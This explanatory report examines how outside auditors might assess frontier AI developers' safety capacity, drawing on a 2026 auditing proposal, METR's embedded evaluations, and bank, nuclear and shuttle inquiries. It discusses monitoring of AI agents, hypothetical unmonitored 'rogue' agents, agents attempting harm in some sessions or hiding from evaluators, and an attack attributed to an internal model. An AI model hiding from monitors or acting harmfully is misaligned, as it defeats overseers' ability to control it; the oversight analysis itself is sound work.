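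An auditor could avoid much of this difficulty by starting with the computing jobs that the company says are safety work. The company has a reason to overstate these, so the auditor would pick some at random, read the code and talk to the people who ran them. The auditor could check staff the same way, by drawing 100 names from the payroll, looking at what each person did in the past month, and reporting the share of time spent on safety under several definitions. Repeating this a year later with the same definitions would show that the 90 retitled engineers were still doing the same work.

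In the summer of 2023, an auditor could have asked OpenAI to put in writing how many chips its Superalignment pledge covered, for which teams and by what date. The auditor would then have needed only to compare that schedule with each quarter's budget and list the requests that managers refused. Three quarters ended between the announcement and the team's dissolution, so the public could have read about the shortage while the team still existed.

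The auditor could also find out why only 50 of the 100,000 transcripts flagged at Anthropic each week reach a person. Suppose the auditor took a random sample of 300 from the other 99,950 and found three that somebody should have read. The best estimate would be about 1,000 such transcripts a week, though with so small a sample the true number could be from about 200 to 2,900. Even if it were 200, Anthropic would need several times as many people reading transcripts, or a better filter.

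## Proposals to audit the whole company

No outside examiner has yet had a mandate wide enough to draw names from an AI developer's payroll, read its alert queue and follow up whatever looked wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) describes how such an examiner might work. Under its definition, an auditor verifies a developer's claims about its safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices "against relevant standards". Both tasks require deep access to non-public information.

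Many of the paper's nearly 50 authors work for organisations that would carry out these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in more auditing. But they were strict about what counts as an audit. They wrote that auditing in their full sense did not exist yet, though they counted METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first examples at the lowest level. METR had been just as strict in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, where it asked people not to regard its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as audits. It had lacked the access for a proper evaluation and the right to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally expected the results to affect a release.

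### Why testing models is not enough

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company to avoid what they call an abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the danger the company poses. A developer keeps many versions of its models, including research models that only its own staff use, so a clean report on the public chatbot may leave out the riskiest system. OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face attack mainly on an internal research model, which an audit of its public products would have missed. A tested model can also become more dangerous the next week if staff give it a new tool or loosen a filter.

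Information security is in scope for a similar reason. A developer may guard its public service well but keep its model weights in poorly protected storage. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the company's filters.

The case for examining how a company makes safety decisions is less direct. An auditor reads many documents by the company's staff, and needs to know who wrote them and what incentives they had. An auditor who learns from interviews that one department habitually cuts corners also knows where to look for a missing safeguard.

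The lead auditor has to combine evidence about the models and the systems around them, the computing hardware, and governance. The hardware evidence covers how much computing power the company has and how the company divides it. The governance evidence covers the company's safety culture and how clearly it assigns responsibility.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. The levels measure the auditor's confidence, not the company's merit, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Each level adds to the access the auditor has at the level before.

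| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What the audit can detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, with safeguards on or off; some documents; key staff | Glaring gaps | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Safety cases, decision records, computing allocation, past incidents, staff from several departments | Negligence in the areas sampled | $1 million or more |
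| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, and internal messages about safety | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, and premises at short notice | Deliberate, well-resourced deception | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are rough estimates. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January, its authors expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if heavy investment began soon.

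METR's employee-like access at Anthropic seems to fall between the second and third levels. An AAL-3 auditor could examine anything, but Anthropic withholds some material from METR, such as its models' architecture.

### One claim at four levels

Suppose a developer claims to monitor every AI agent working inside the company. Its register lists 20,000 agents, all monitored. But a research team is also running 400 unmonitored agents on its own machines, and nobody has entered them in the register.

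At AAL-1, the auditor reads the monitoring policy, interviews the person in charge and gets a signed statement that the policy covers all agents. The auditor could then report finding no glaring gap between the claim and the documents. Auditors at this level largely take the company's statements at face value, so they would probably miss the 400 agents.

An AAL-2 auditor wants direct evidence. The auditor might draw 300 agents at random from the register and check that each has monitoring records. If all 300 do, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 registered agents lack a monitor, though that could still be up to 200 agents. The sample doesn't cover unregistered agents. The auditor might hear of them in an interview or notice an odd entry in the computing records, but a fair report would limit its conclusion to registered agents.

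At AAL-3 the auditor can start from the chips instead. The 400 agents use computing power, so the chips will have run for more hours than the registered agents used. After a year of continuous checks, the auditor could report that the company had monitored every agent above an agreed size. The auditor would also know if somebody had switched a monitor off, even for a weekend.

AAL-4 covers the possibility that managers are hiding the 400 agents and forging the records. Several independent audit teams would check one another's work, using hardware that signs a record of what it runs. They would also offer rewards to employees who reported unaccounted-for computing power. The auditors could then say that the claim held even if the company had tried hard to cheat. Brundage and colleagues don't think this is feasible yet, and they warn that no verification system gives an absolute guarantee.

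These conclusions all concern whether a monitor watches each agent. The hypothetical company with ten alert reviewers could pass this claim at the highest level even if nobody read most of its alerts.

### Verifying claims and judging what is enough

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do more than verify a company's claims. They point out that if a developer says only that it "thought about safety" before a release, verifying this would be of little use. Their auditors would therefore also compare the company with regulations and industry best practice, including informal practice. An auditor of Birch, the imaginary Illinois developer that promised only to test its models, could then report that rivals test for far longer. Auditors could also choose their methods and change the scope partway through, because a narrow scope can let a company meet its commitments "in form but not in substance".

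The paper contains less about whether a company has enough people and money. Its discussion of adequate resources concerns the auditor's computing power, tools and time. Its list of 37 kinds of evidence includes organisation charts, computing records and board minutes, but no headcount of safety staff and no safety budget. The list isn't meant to be complete, and some of its items would reveal a shortage anyway. For example, "request tickets" and escalation threads would show who had asked for more chips and what answer they got.

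The paper treats culture more fully, suggesting an in-depth assessment once or twice a year and including a culture assessment across departments at AAL-3. But its authors knew of no outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture. The paper cites an example from aviation. Boeing relied on some of its own employees to represent the American aviation regulator in certifying the 737 MAX, which later had two crashes that killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39 per cent reported undue pressure from management and 29 per cent feared the consequences of reporting safety concerns. An auditor could probably collect similar figures at an AI developer within a few weeks.

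An auditor working under this proposal may therefore judge whether a company has enough capacity, and at AAL-2 would have much of the evidence. But the auditor has no standard for how much is enough.

### The industry's narrower account

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own body, gives outsiders a smaller role. In its account, a developer's internal teams carry out one assessment of what a model can do and another of the safeguards. Outsiders may support either assessment "where appropriate", but they do not examine the developer's hardware or governance as separate subjects.

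A developer that doubts its own biology tests can hire a specialist for a few weeks, show that person only what the question requires, and get an answer before release. A full audit would be slower and would expose more secrets. But a company won't commission a check on a problem it hasn't noticed. The developer with 400 unregistered agents might hire somebody to measure how often its monitors catch bad behaviour and get an accurate figure, without either of them learning that some agents had no monitor at all.

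Apollo Research, a specialist of the kind the Forum has in mind, wants more than this. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that how a company handles and controls a model can matter as much to the model's safety as the model itself. One example is whether the company's monitors cover all its deployments. Another is how the company responds to worrying behaviour, which an outsider can't learn by testing a finished model.

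### METR's alignment assessments

In October 2026, METR proposed a method for assessing alignment across a developer's AI agents. According to Mother Jones, the method is meant to establish the worst plausible outcomes those agents could cause. METR wants evaluators to run their own experiments, ideally with employee-like access to the company's code and infrastructure, including its training code and simulation tools. Reuters reported that METR also asked developers that month to let evaluators interview staff in private.

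METR's inquiry at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack differed from an alignment assessment because it started from a known event. The researchers had a period of less than three weeks and a set of records, and they had to explain what the agents had done. In an alignment assessment, evaluators have to consider what agents that have done nothing wrong so far might do with more freedom, better tools or a reason to hide. They can't settle that by reading old transcripts, so they need to run experiments. They also need employees to tell them which odd results the company has seen and not written up.

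A precedent is METR's early 2026 study of possible rogue deployments at four companies. No incident had prompted the study, and METR tentatively planned to repeat it late that year.

An assessment of worst outcomes can lead to questions about staff. Suppose agents attempt something harmful in one session out of 100,000, and the company runs 10 million sessions a month. If the monitors flag 95 of the 100 attempts, they miss five, and the other 95 may also do damage if the alerts wait three days for a response. An evaluator who measured only how often agents attempt harm would have assessed the models but not this delay, which depends on how many people read alerts and what they are allowed to do about them. But the assessment is still about alignment, and an evaluator who concluded that the agents almost never misbehave might reasonably stop before counting reviewers.

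### Nobody has agreed how much safety is enough

Brundage and colleagues accept that there are no generally agreed and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. Without them, a company could fairly complain that an auditor who called its team too small was only giving an opinion. Comparing the company with industry best practice would help little if the whole industry is short of people, which is also a problem with the European code's definition of "appropriate".

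Companies can game a standard that specifies a number. If auditors required one reviewer for every 50 alerts a day, a company could comply by making its monitors less sensitive. The paper's remedy is to keep the goals stable and let the methods change, under a public-interest body modelled on the PCAOB that would set standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw the credentials of bad auditors. The paper also mentions proposals for governments to set a level of risk that companies must stay below, while private institutions work out how. This would greatly help a capacity reviewer, who could ask whether ten people keep the risk below the limit rather than whether ten is a normal number.

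Until governments do this, auditors will have to use their own judgment, as financial auditors often do. Under the paper's proposal, the company could respond to a draft, and its objections would go on the record where appropriate. A reader could then see that the auditor wanted 80 reviewers, that the company thought 24 were enough, and which forecast each had used. Such a report seems more useful than one that omits the subject because the two sides disagree.

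### Trade secrets

Developers have good reason to worry that auditors could expose confidential information. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier companies. An auditor who works for several rivals could also accidentally pass useful information from one to another. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computing and training information among the things the company can't publish, and a capacity reviewer would want to see the computing information.

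Other industries have found ways to share such material. In a merger, a "clean team" may read a rival's confidential files if its members take no part in decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict. AI auditors could work on company premises using company laptops, and different auditors could see different parts of the business. Technical methods are less advanced. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that lets both sides keep their material private during a test, but so far only on small systems not used in production.

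Secrecy also matters less for some subjects than for others. A rival could learn a lot from a developer's training code but very little from how many people read its alerts at night. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, a developer could still withhold records such as its payroll, but if it had no good reason, the auditor would treat the refusal as evidence against it, as financial auditors may.

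### Who pays the auditor

Brundage and colleagues use the energy company Enron as a warning. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore audited work it had helped to design, and risked losing both fees if it upset Enron.

The paper proposes barring lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit and separating auditing from consulting. It also recommends that audit firms avoid depending on one client. Other professions often cap a single client's share of a firm's fees at 10 or 15 per cent, which is difficult with so few frontier developers. A firm that worked only for developers and charged them all the same would need at least seven clients to stay below 15 per cent.

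The evaluators' open letter would bar embedded evaluators from having other significant business with the developer, such as Accenture's joint group with Anthropic. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. A firm of Accenture's size would probably meet these conditions.

Even if nonprofits refuse fees, as METR does for its risk assessments, they rely on companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for access to models. Probably only a law or a binding contract can ensure that they don't lose that access over a critical report.

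Insurers, regulators or an industry levy could pay instead. Insurers would want accurate reports because they lose money when an auditor is too lenient, although some have begun to exclude harm from AI from their policies altogether. An independent body could collect the levy and choose the auditor. The sums needn't be large. For a developer with revenue of $40 billion a year, 0.1 per cent would be $40 million. Brundage and colleagues don't choose between these models, because there is little evidence on which works best. They wanted progress by the end of 2026, but in the autumn's agreements OpenAI and Anthropic still chose their own evaluators.

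### A few hundred people

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the organisations specialising in outside safety evaluation of frontier AI had only a few hundred full-time employees in total. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

Money is becoming less of a constraint. An AAL-3 audit at $5 million a year for each of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index would cost $45 million annually. METR's recent $71 million in commitments could cover all nine for about a year and a half if METR spent the money on nothing else. But if each audit needed 20 people, the nine would occupy 180, a large part of the specialised workforce. METR has been growing, and its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes hiring researchers from leading PhD programmes and moving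 some contractors into permanent jobs. New researchers still need time to learn how a frontier developer works.

Brundage and colleagues think the field could already provide broad coverage at the lower levels. For the higher levels, they suggest that a lead auditor bring in accountants, lawyers, security testers and academics for the parts that suit them. They also expect auditors to automate much of the work. But in METR's experience at OpenAI, the AI agents that read the transcripts were often wrong and overconfident.

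A review of staffing and budgets would suffer less from the shortage of qualified reviewers than a review of alignment. An accountant can trace a refused budget request, and a labour lawyer can interview a nervous employee. It is harder to find an independent person who can judge whether a monitoring team is too small, because most people with that experience got it at a frontier developer and may still own shares in one. The paper would let a recent employee work on an audit in a narrow technical role, with the shareholding disclosed, but not lead it.

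## What bank, nuclear and space shuttle inquiries found about capacity

There is no agreed way to judge whether an AI developer's safety team is large enough, but investigators in older industries have faced much the same problem. After a space shuttle broke up, a nuclear reactor corroded dangerously and a large bank collapsed, official American inquiries examined both the immediate causes and the money, staff and authority behind them.

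### Columbia: from the foam to the budget

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off 81.7 seconds after launch and breached the left wing. "The foam did it," said Scott Hubbard, the only NASA official on the investigation board, according to Space.com's *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*.

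NASA convened the Columbia Accident Investigation Board and wrote its charter, then revised it to make the board more independent after members of Congress objected. The board decided early on to put the accident in context, because it doubted that chance alone was to blame. Its 13 members and about 120 investigators worked for nearly seven months and evaluated the safety of the whole shuttle programme. They wrote that investigators too often blame only the last step in a complex process, when earlier steps may be just as much at fault (*Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*).

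Some of those earlier steps were budget decisions. Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40 per cent in the 1990s. The programme employed about 30,000 people in 1993 and about 17,500 in 2002, most of them contractors. Managers were also trying to meet a February 2004 launch date for a part of the International Space Station, and NASA headquarters had sent out a screensaver that counted down to it.

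The board also examined who could overrule the schedule. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get photographs of the damaged area, but managers didn't obtain them. The safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding and had little influence on the discussion. Board member Stephen Turcotte told reporters that the programme should not be deciding its own margins.

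The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority with complete control over the shuttle's specifications and over any waiver allowing it to fly with a part that didn't meet them. NASA headquarters would fund this authority directly, and it would not be responsible for cost or schedule. The board also wanted an independent safety organisation with authority over safety staff at every level, according to the executive summary published by Spaceflight Now. Universe Today's *Columbia Accident Report Released* counts 29 recommendations, 15 of which NASA had to carry out before the shuttle flew again. Most of the 15 dealt with the physical cause, but one required a detailed plan for the new authority.

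The board compared the programme with what it had been ten years earlier, followed a few requests to see what happened to them, and asked who could say no. It deliberately didn't prescribe a detailed organisation, and it didn't say how many engineers there should be. An examiner could make the same checks at an AI developer, even without an industry standard for staffing. The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack couldn't make them with three researchers and a fixed list of questions about the agents.

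The board could not give NASA orders. Its report had influence because NASA's administrator had promised to follow the recommendations and Congress controlled NASA's budget. Even so, a large piece of foam came off the tank on the next flight, in July 2005, though it missed the shuttle.

### Davis-Besse: green indicators

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, found a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked out and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held in the pressure, and it wasn't designed to do that. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* notes that the workers found the cavity by chance.

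Davis-Besse's performance indicators had all been green, meaning that the plant needed only routine inspection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, had introduced these colour-coded indicators two years earlier to track such things as unplanned shutdowns and leaks of cooling water. More water was leaking from unknown places at the plant than before, but the amount was still only a fraction of the one gallon a minute that the licence allowed.

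The indicators also reflected an assumption from 1993. That year the industry concluded that severe corrosion of the lid was unlikely because staff would notice a leaking nozzle first, and the NRC agreed, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*. No indicator tracked whether staff were checking for leaks, and the operator had repeatedly put off cutting openings that would have made the lid easier to inspect and clean.

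The NRC stations resident inspectors at every plant, but this didn't solve the problem at Davis-Besse. In 2000, the plant's staff showed a resident inspector a photograph of rust and boric acid on the reactor's lid. Rust was also clogging air filters elsewhere in the building, so workers had to change them far more often than usual. Nobody connected the clogged filters with the rust on the lid.

The NRC then had a task force investigate the agency's own regulatory processes. The task force's report, *Degradation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station Reactor Pressure Vessel Head* (Howell, 2002), describes this as an independent evaluation and concludes that the damage was preventable. The task force found that the NRC, the operator and the industry had failed to follow up on experience at other plants, that the operator had not given safety problems enough attention, and that the NRC had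 not brought together what it already knew when it assessed the plant. It also found that staffing problems in the regional office had weakened oversight. It made 51 recommendations to the NRC, and senior managers endorsed all but two (NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*).

The NRC could also have shut the plant sooner. In the autumn of 2001 its staff drafted an order to close Davis-Besse by the end of the year so that the operator could inspect the nozzles. The operator objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. The agency had the legal power to close it, but didn't know about the cavity and accepted the argument that a few more weeks would add little risk.

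The NRC added safety culture to its inspection programme in July 2006, after its commissioners asked for it in 2004. When inspectors find a fault, they now consider whether a weakness in the plant's safety culture contributed to it. One weakness on their list is a lack of resources, including people and equipment. If a plant's performance gets bad enough, the NRC can ask the operator to assess its safety culture, and in the worst cases the NRC sends its own team to do so.

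This brings capacity into the inspections, but usually only once something has gone wrong. An inspector who finds no fault has no finding to link a weakness in capacity to. A plant with ratings as green as Davis-Besse's in 2001 might therefore still avoid a full assessment of its culture, unless its inspectors had learned to take warning signs such as rusty filters more seriously.

### Silicon Valley Bank: 31 open findings

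At the largest American banks, examiners work on the premises all year. Teams in regional offices monitor other banks and visit to examine particular subjects. Both groups read internal documents, meet staff and rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, loan quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether it can pay out what customers want to withdraw) and sensitivity to market changes. The Federal Reserve also rates the governance and controls of the largest banks' parent companies. A profitable bank with plenty of capital can still get a poor rating because its risk department is too weak.

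Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies, and its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021. It invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and the bank failed the next day. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, ordered a review that covered the bank, the rules that applied to it and the Fed's own supervision from 2017 to 8 March 2023 (Federal Reserve Board, 2023).

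Late in 2021, examiners issued six findings on how SVB managed liquidity, and in May 2022 they issued three more on its board, risk management and internal audit. SVB had no chief risk officer for most of 2022. In August 2022, the examiners lowered its management rating to 3, which is less than satisfactory. When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

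The examiners also missed a good deal. They had rated SVB's management satisfactory until that August, and they still rated its liquidity satisfactory when it ran out of money. SVB had repeatedly exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk. In 2022, managers changed an assumption in the bank's model about how long customers would keep their deposits, which reduced the risk the model showed without making the bank safer.

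The Federal Reserve Board blamed SVB's directors and managers first. But it also found that its own supervisors hadn't understood how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and hadn't done enough to make the bank fix the weaknesses they did find. After the August downgrade, supervisors began drafting an agreement that would have committed SVB to fix its problems, but they hadn't delivered it when the bank failed seven months later.

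The Fed had a capacity problem too. From 2016 to 2022 the banking industry's assets grew by 37 per cent while the Fed's supervisory staff shrank by 3 per cent, so each employee had about 41 per cent more assets to oversee. KQED reported that the Fed's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure also blamed 2019 rule changes that spared all but the biggest banks from strict scrutiny, and a cultural shift towards less assertive supervision. The newsletter bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, considered the conclusions about this shift the most interesting and "the most nebulous". That complaint is fair, and assessments of an AI developer's culture will probably face it too.

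Other critics disputed the Fed's explanation of SVB's failure. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* pointed to inflation and the Fed's own tightening of financial conditions, whereas the Fed had blamed looser rules for midsize banks. The Fed's report had conceded that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure, though they would probably have made SVB more resilient (Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023)).

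### Process or financial risk

Both sides of a dispute about what examiners should look at have since used SVB's 31 findings as evidence. Michelle Bowman took over bank supervision at the Fed in June 2025. That autumn the Fed told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and not to give too much attention to processes, procedures and documentation. In October 2025 two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed to limit formal findings mostly to practices that had materially harmed a bank's finances or probably would. The Fed also planned to cut its supervisory staff by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026.

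There are good reasons for bank examiners to focus on financial risk rather than governance. Bowman pointed out that about two-thirds of the largest institutions had an unsatisfactory rating in early 2024, although most of them met the Fed's expectations for capital and liquidity. If most banks fail an examination and none of them is in trouble, the examination is a poor measure of danger. A long list of findings can also distract from the important ones. SVB's managers had dozens of items to work through while the bonds that would cause the bank to fail lost value. Judgments about governance are also partly subjective, so a bank may spend a lot of money on paperwork to satisfy one examiner's preferences.

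Barr, who stayed on as a Fed governor, replied that weak management and controls usually come before losses, and that by the time a problem is plainly financial, it may be too late to fix. SVB's failure supports his view, because its bonds looked harmless while interest rates were low, and the sign of trouble was that nobody in charge was managing the risk. In November 2025 the Fed also changed its rating rules so that a bank's parent company could have one deficient mark and still count as well managed. SVB's parent had one such mark in 2022, for governance and controls, so it would apparently have counted as well managed under the new rules.

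SVB's failure partly supports both sides. Its interest-rate risk was a material financial risk by any definition, and examiners who concentrated on such risks might have acted sooner. The findings about its board and risk department help to explain why the bank didn't deal with the risk itself.

The dispute suggests that anyone who reviews an AI developer's capacity should state what harm each shortage could allow. A three-day queue of alerts about agents with internet access deserves a prominent finding, while missing minutes from a committee meeting probably don't. Bank examiners can fall back on financial measures such as the capital ratio, but AI developers have no equivalent. Nobody knows how to express a model's safety in one number, so reviewers have to rely more on evidence about staff, controls and authority.

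### Hindsight

All three inquiries began with a known failure, which made the relevant shortages much easier to see. An investigator who already knows that foam destroyed the shuttle will find the memos about foam. But every large organisation turns down budget requests, and most of those refusals cause no harm. The smaller shuttle workforce flew dozens of missions safely before the Columbia accident.

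In two cases, though, reviewers recognised a lack of capacity in advance, so the findings were not only hindsight. In March 2000, almost three years before the accident, an independent team had warned NASA about the effects of the workforce cuts, and NASA had stopped cutting. SVB's examiners criticised its board and risk department ten months before the run. Neither group could predict what the lack of capacity would lead to, or when, and a capacity review of an AI developer probably couldn't be expected to do more.

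The examiners could also measure the organisations against established standards. A reactor licence limits how much water may leak, and banking rules set how much capital a bank must hold. AI evaluators have no similar figure for how many agents one person can safely watch. They would have to rely more on comparisons over time, as the Columbia board did, and such comparisons are less convincing at a company that is a few years old and doubles in size every year.

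### Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic has used bank supervision as its model for embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited banks as a precedent because supervisors sometimes work alongside bank employees. Anthropic repeated the comparison a month later, when six METR employees moved in. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company argued that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators put examiners inside to spot dangers before they reach the public. Anthropic admitted that the parallel isn't perfect.

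The comparison works for access, because an evaluator who can read internal documents and talk to colleagues at lunch will learn things that no published report contains. But the two jobs differ in most other ways.

| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | A government agency | Anthropic |
| Basis for access | Law | Agreement |
| Main subjects | Finances, management, risk controls | Safety practices, incidents, alignment |
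| If they find a danger | Their agency can order changes | They can report it |
| Publication | Ratings and findings are confidential | Allowed, with limited redactions |

Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law expert who is dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, considers AI evaluators' lack of power a fundamental difference from bank supervisors, who can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force out its managers and, in extreme cases, close it. Hill said that if a company picks its evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, the arrangement looks much like an internal compliance department. Albert Ziegler of the security firm XBOW, whose team tests unreleased models for several developers, agreed that evaluators have no veto, but he thinks they can at least force a company to make an informed decision before releasing a model. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI*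 (2026) reports both views from a CNBC story.

SVB both strengthens and complicates Hill's point. Its examiners worked for an agency with all the powers she lists, but legal power is useless if nobody uses it in time, and they were still writing their agreement when the bank collapsed. Evaluators have one advantage over bank examiners, since they can publish their findings. SVB's customers didn't know about the 31 findings because American law keeps such findings secret, partly to avoid starting a run. A report that an AI developer has too few people watching its agents wouldn't start a run, but it might prompt a question from a regulator, an insurer or a large customer, any of whom could put real pressure on the company.

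Independence is a weaker point. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit. Bank examiners also get too close to banks, and one remedy is to move them. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook who supports the comparison, notes in a column published by Al Bayan that one regulator limits its lead examiner to five years at a bank. He proposes a limit of three years for AI.

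The comparison is least convincing on scope. Hughes describes a bank examiner's job as judging whether the leadership manages risk competently, not just whether the paperwork is complete. Amodei wants evaluators to verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the process that trains them. They could do all of that without asking whether the safety teams are large enough. Yet Amodei argues for slowing down on the grounds that risk prevention needs time to keep up with capabilities. If so, evaluators most need to find out whether prevention is keeping up, and rating management as bank examiners do would help.

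Hughes also suggests adapting the stress test, in which the largest American banks must show each year that they could survive a severe recession. He wants AI developers to show that their employees could override or shut down a system in emergency scenarios the company hasn't seen beforehand. This would test capacity directly. If an exercise began at three in the morning and nobody with the authority to stop the agents answered for two hours, the examiner would have evidence of inadequate capacity without having to settle the right number of staff.

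Evaluators' findings could also gain some legal force. Amodei (2026) now writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company wants a law that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to stop a model if its capabilities are dangerous and its safeguards too weak. An independent evaluator's assessment would support the department's case. thezvi quotes Cimino in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and rejects the draft bill, partly because it would override state laws without a strong enough federal standard. The court route would still give evaluators something close to what bank examiners have, a government agency that can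 act on their findings. A judge could then learn that a company had too few people reading its alerts, if the evaluator had been allowed to count them.
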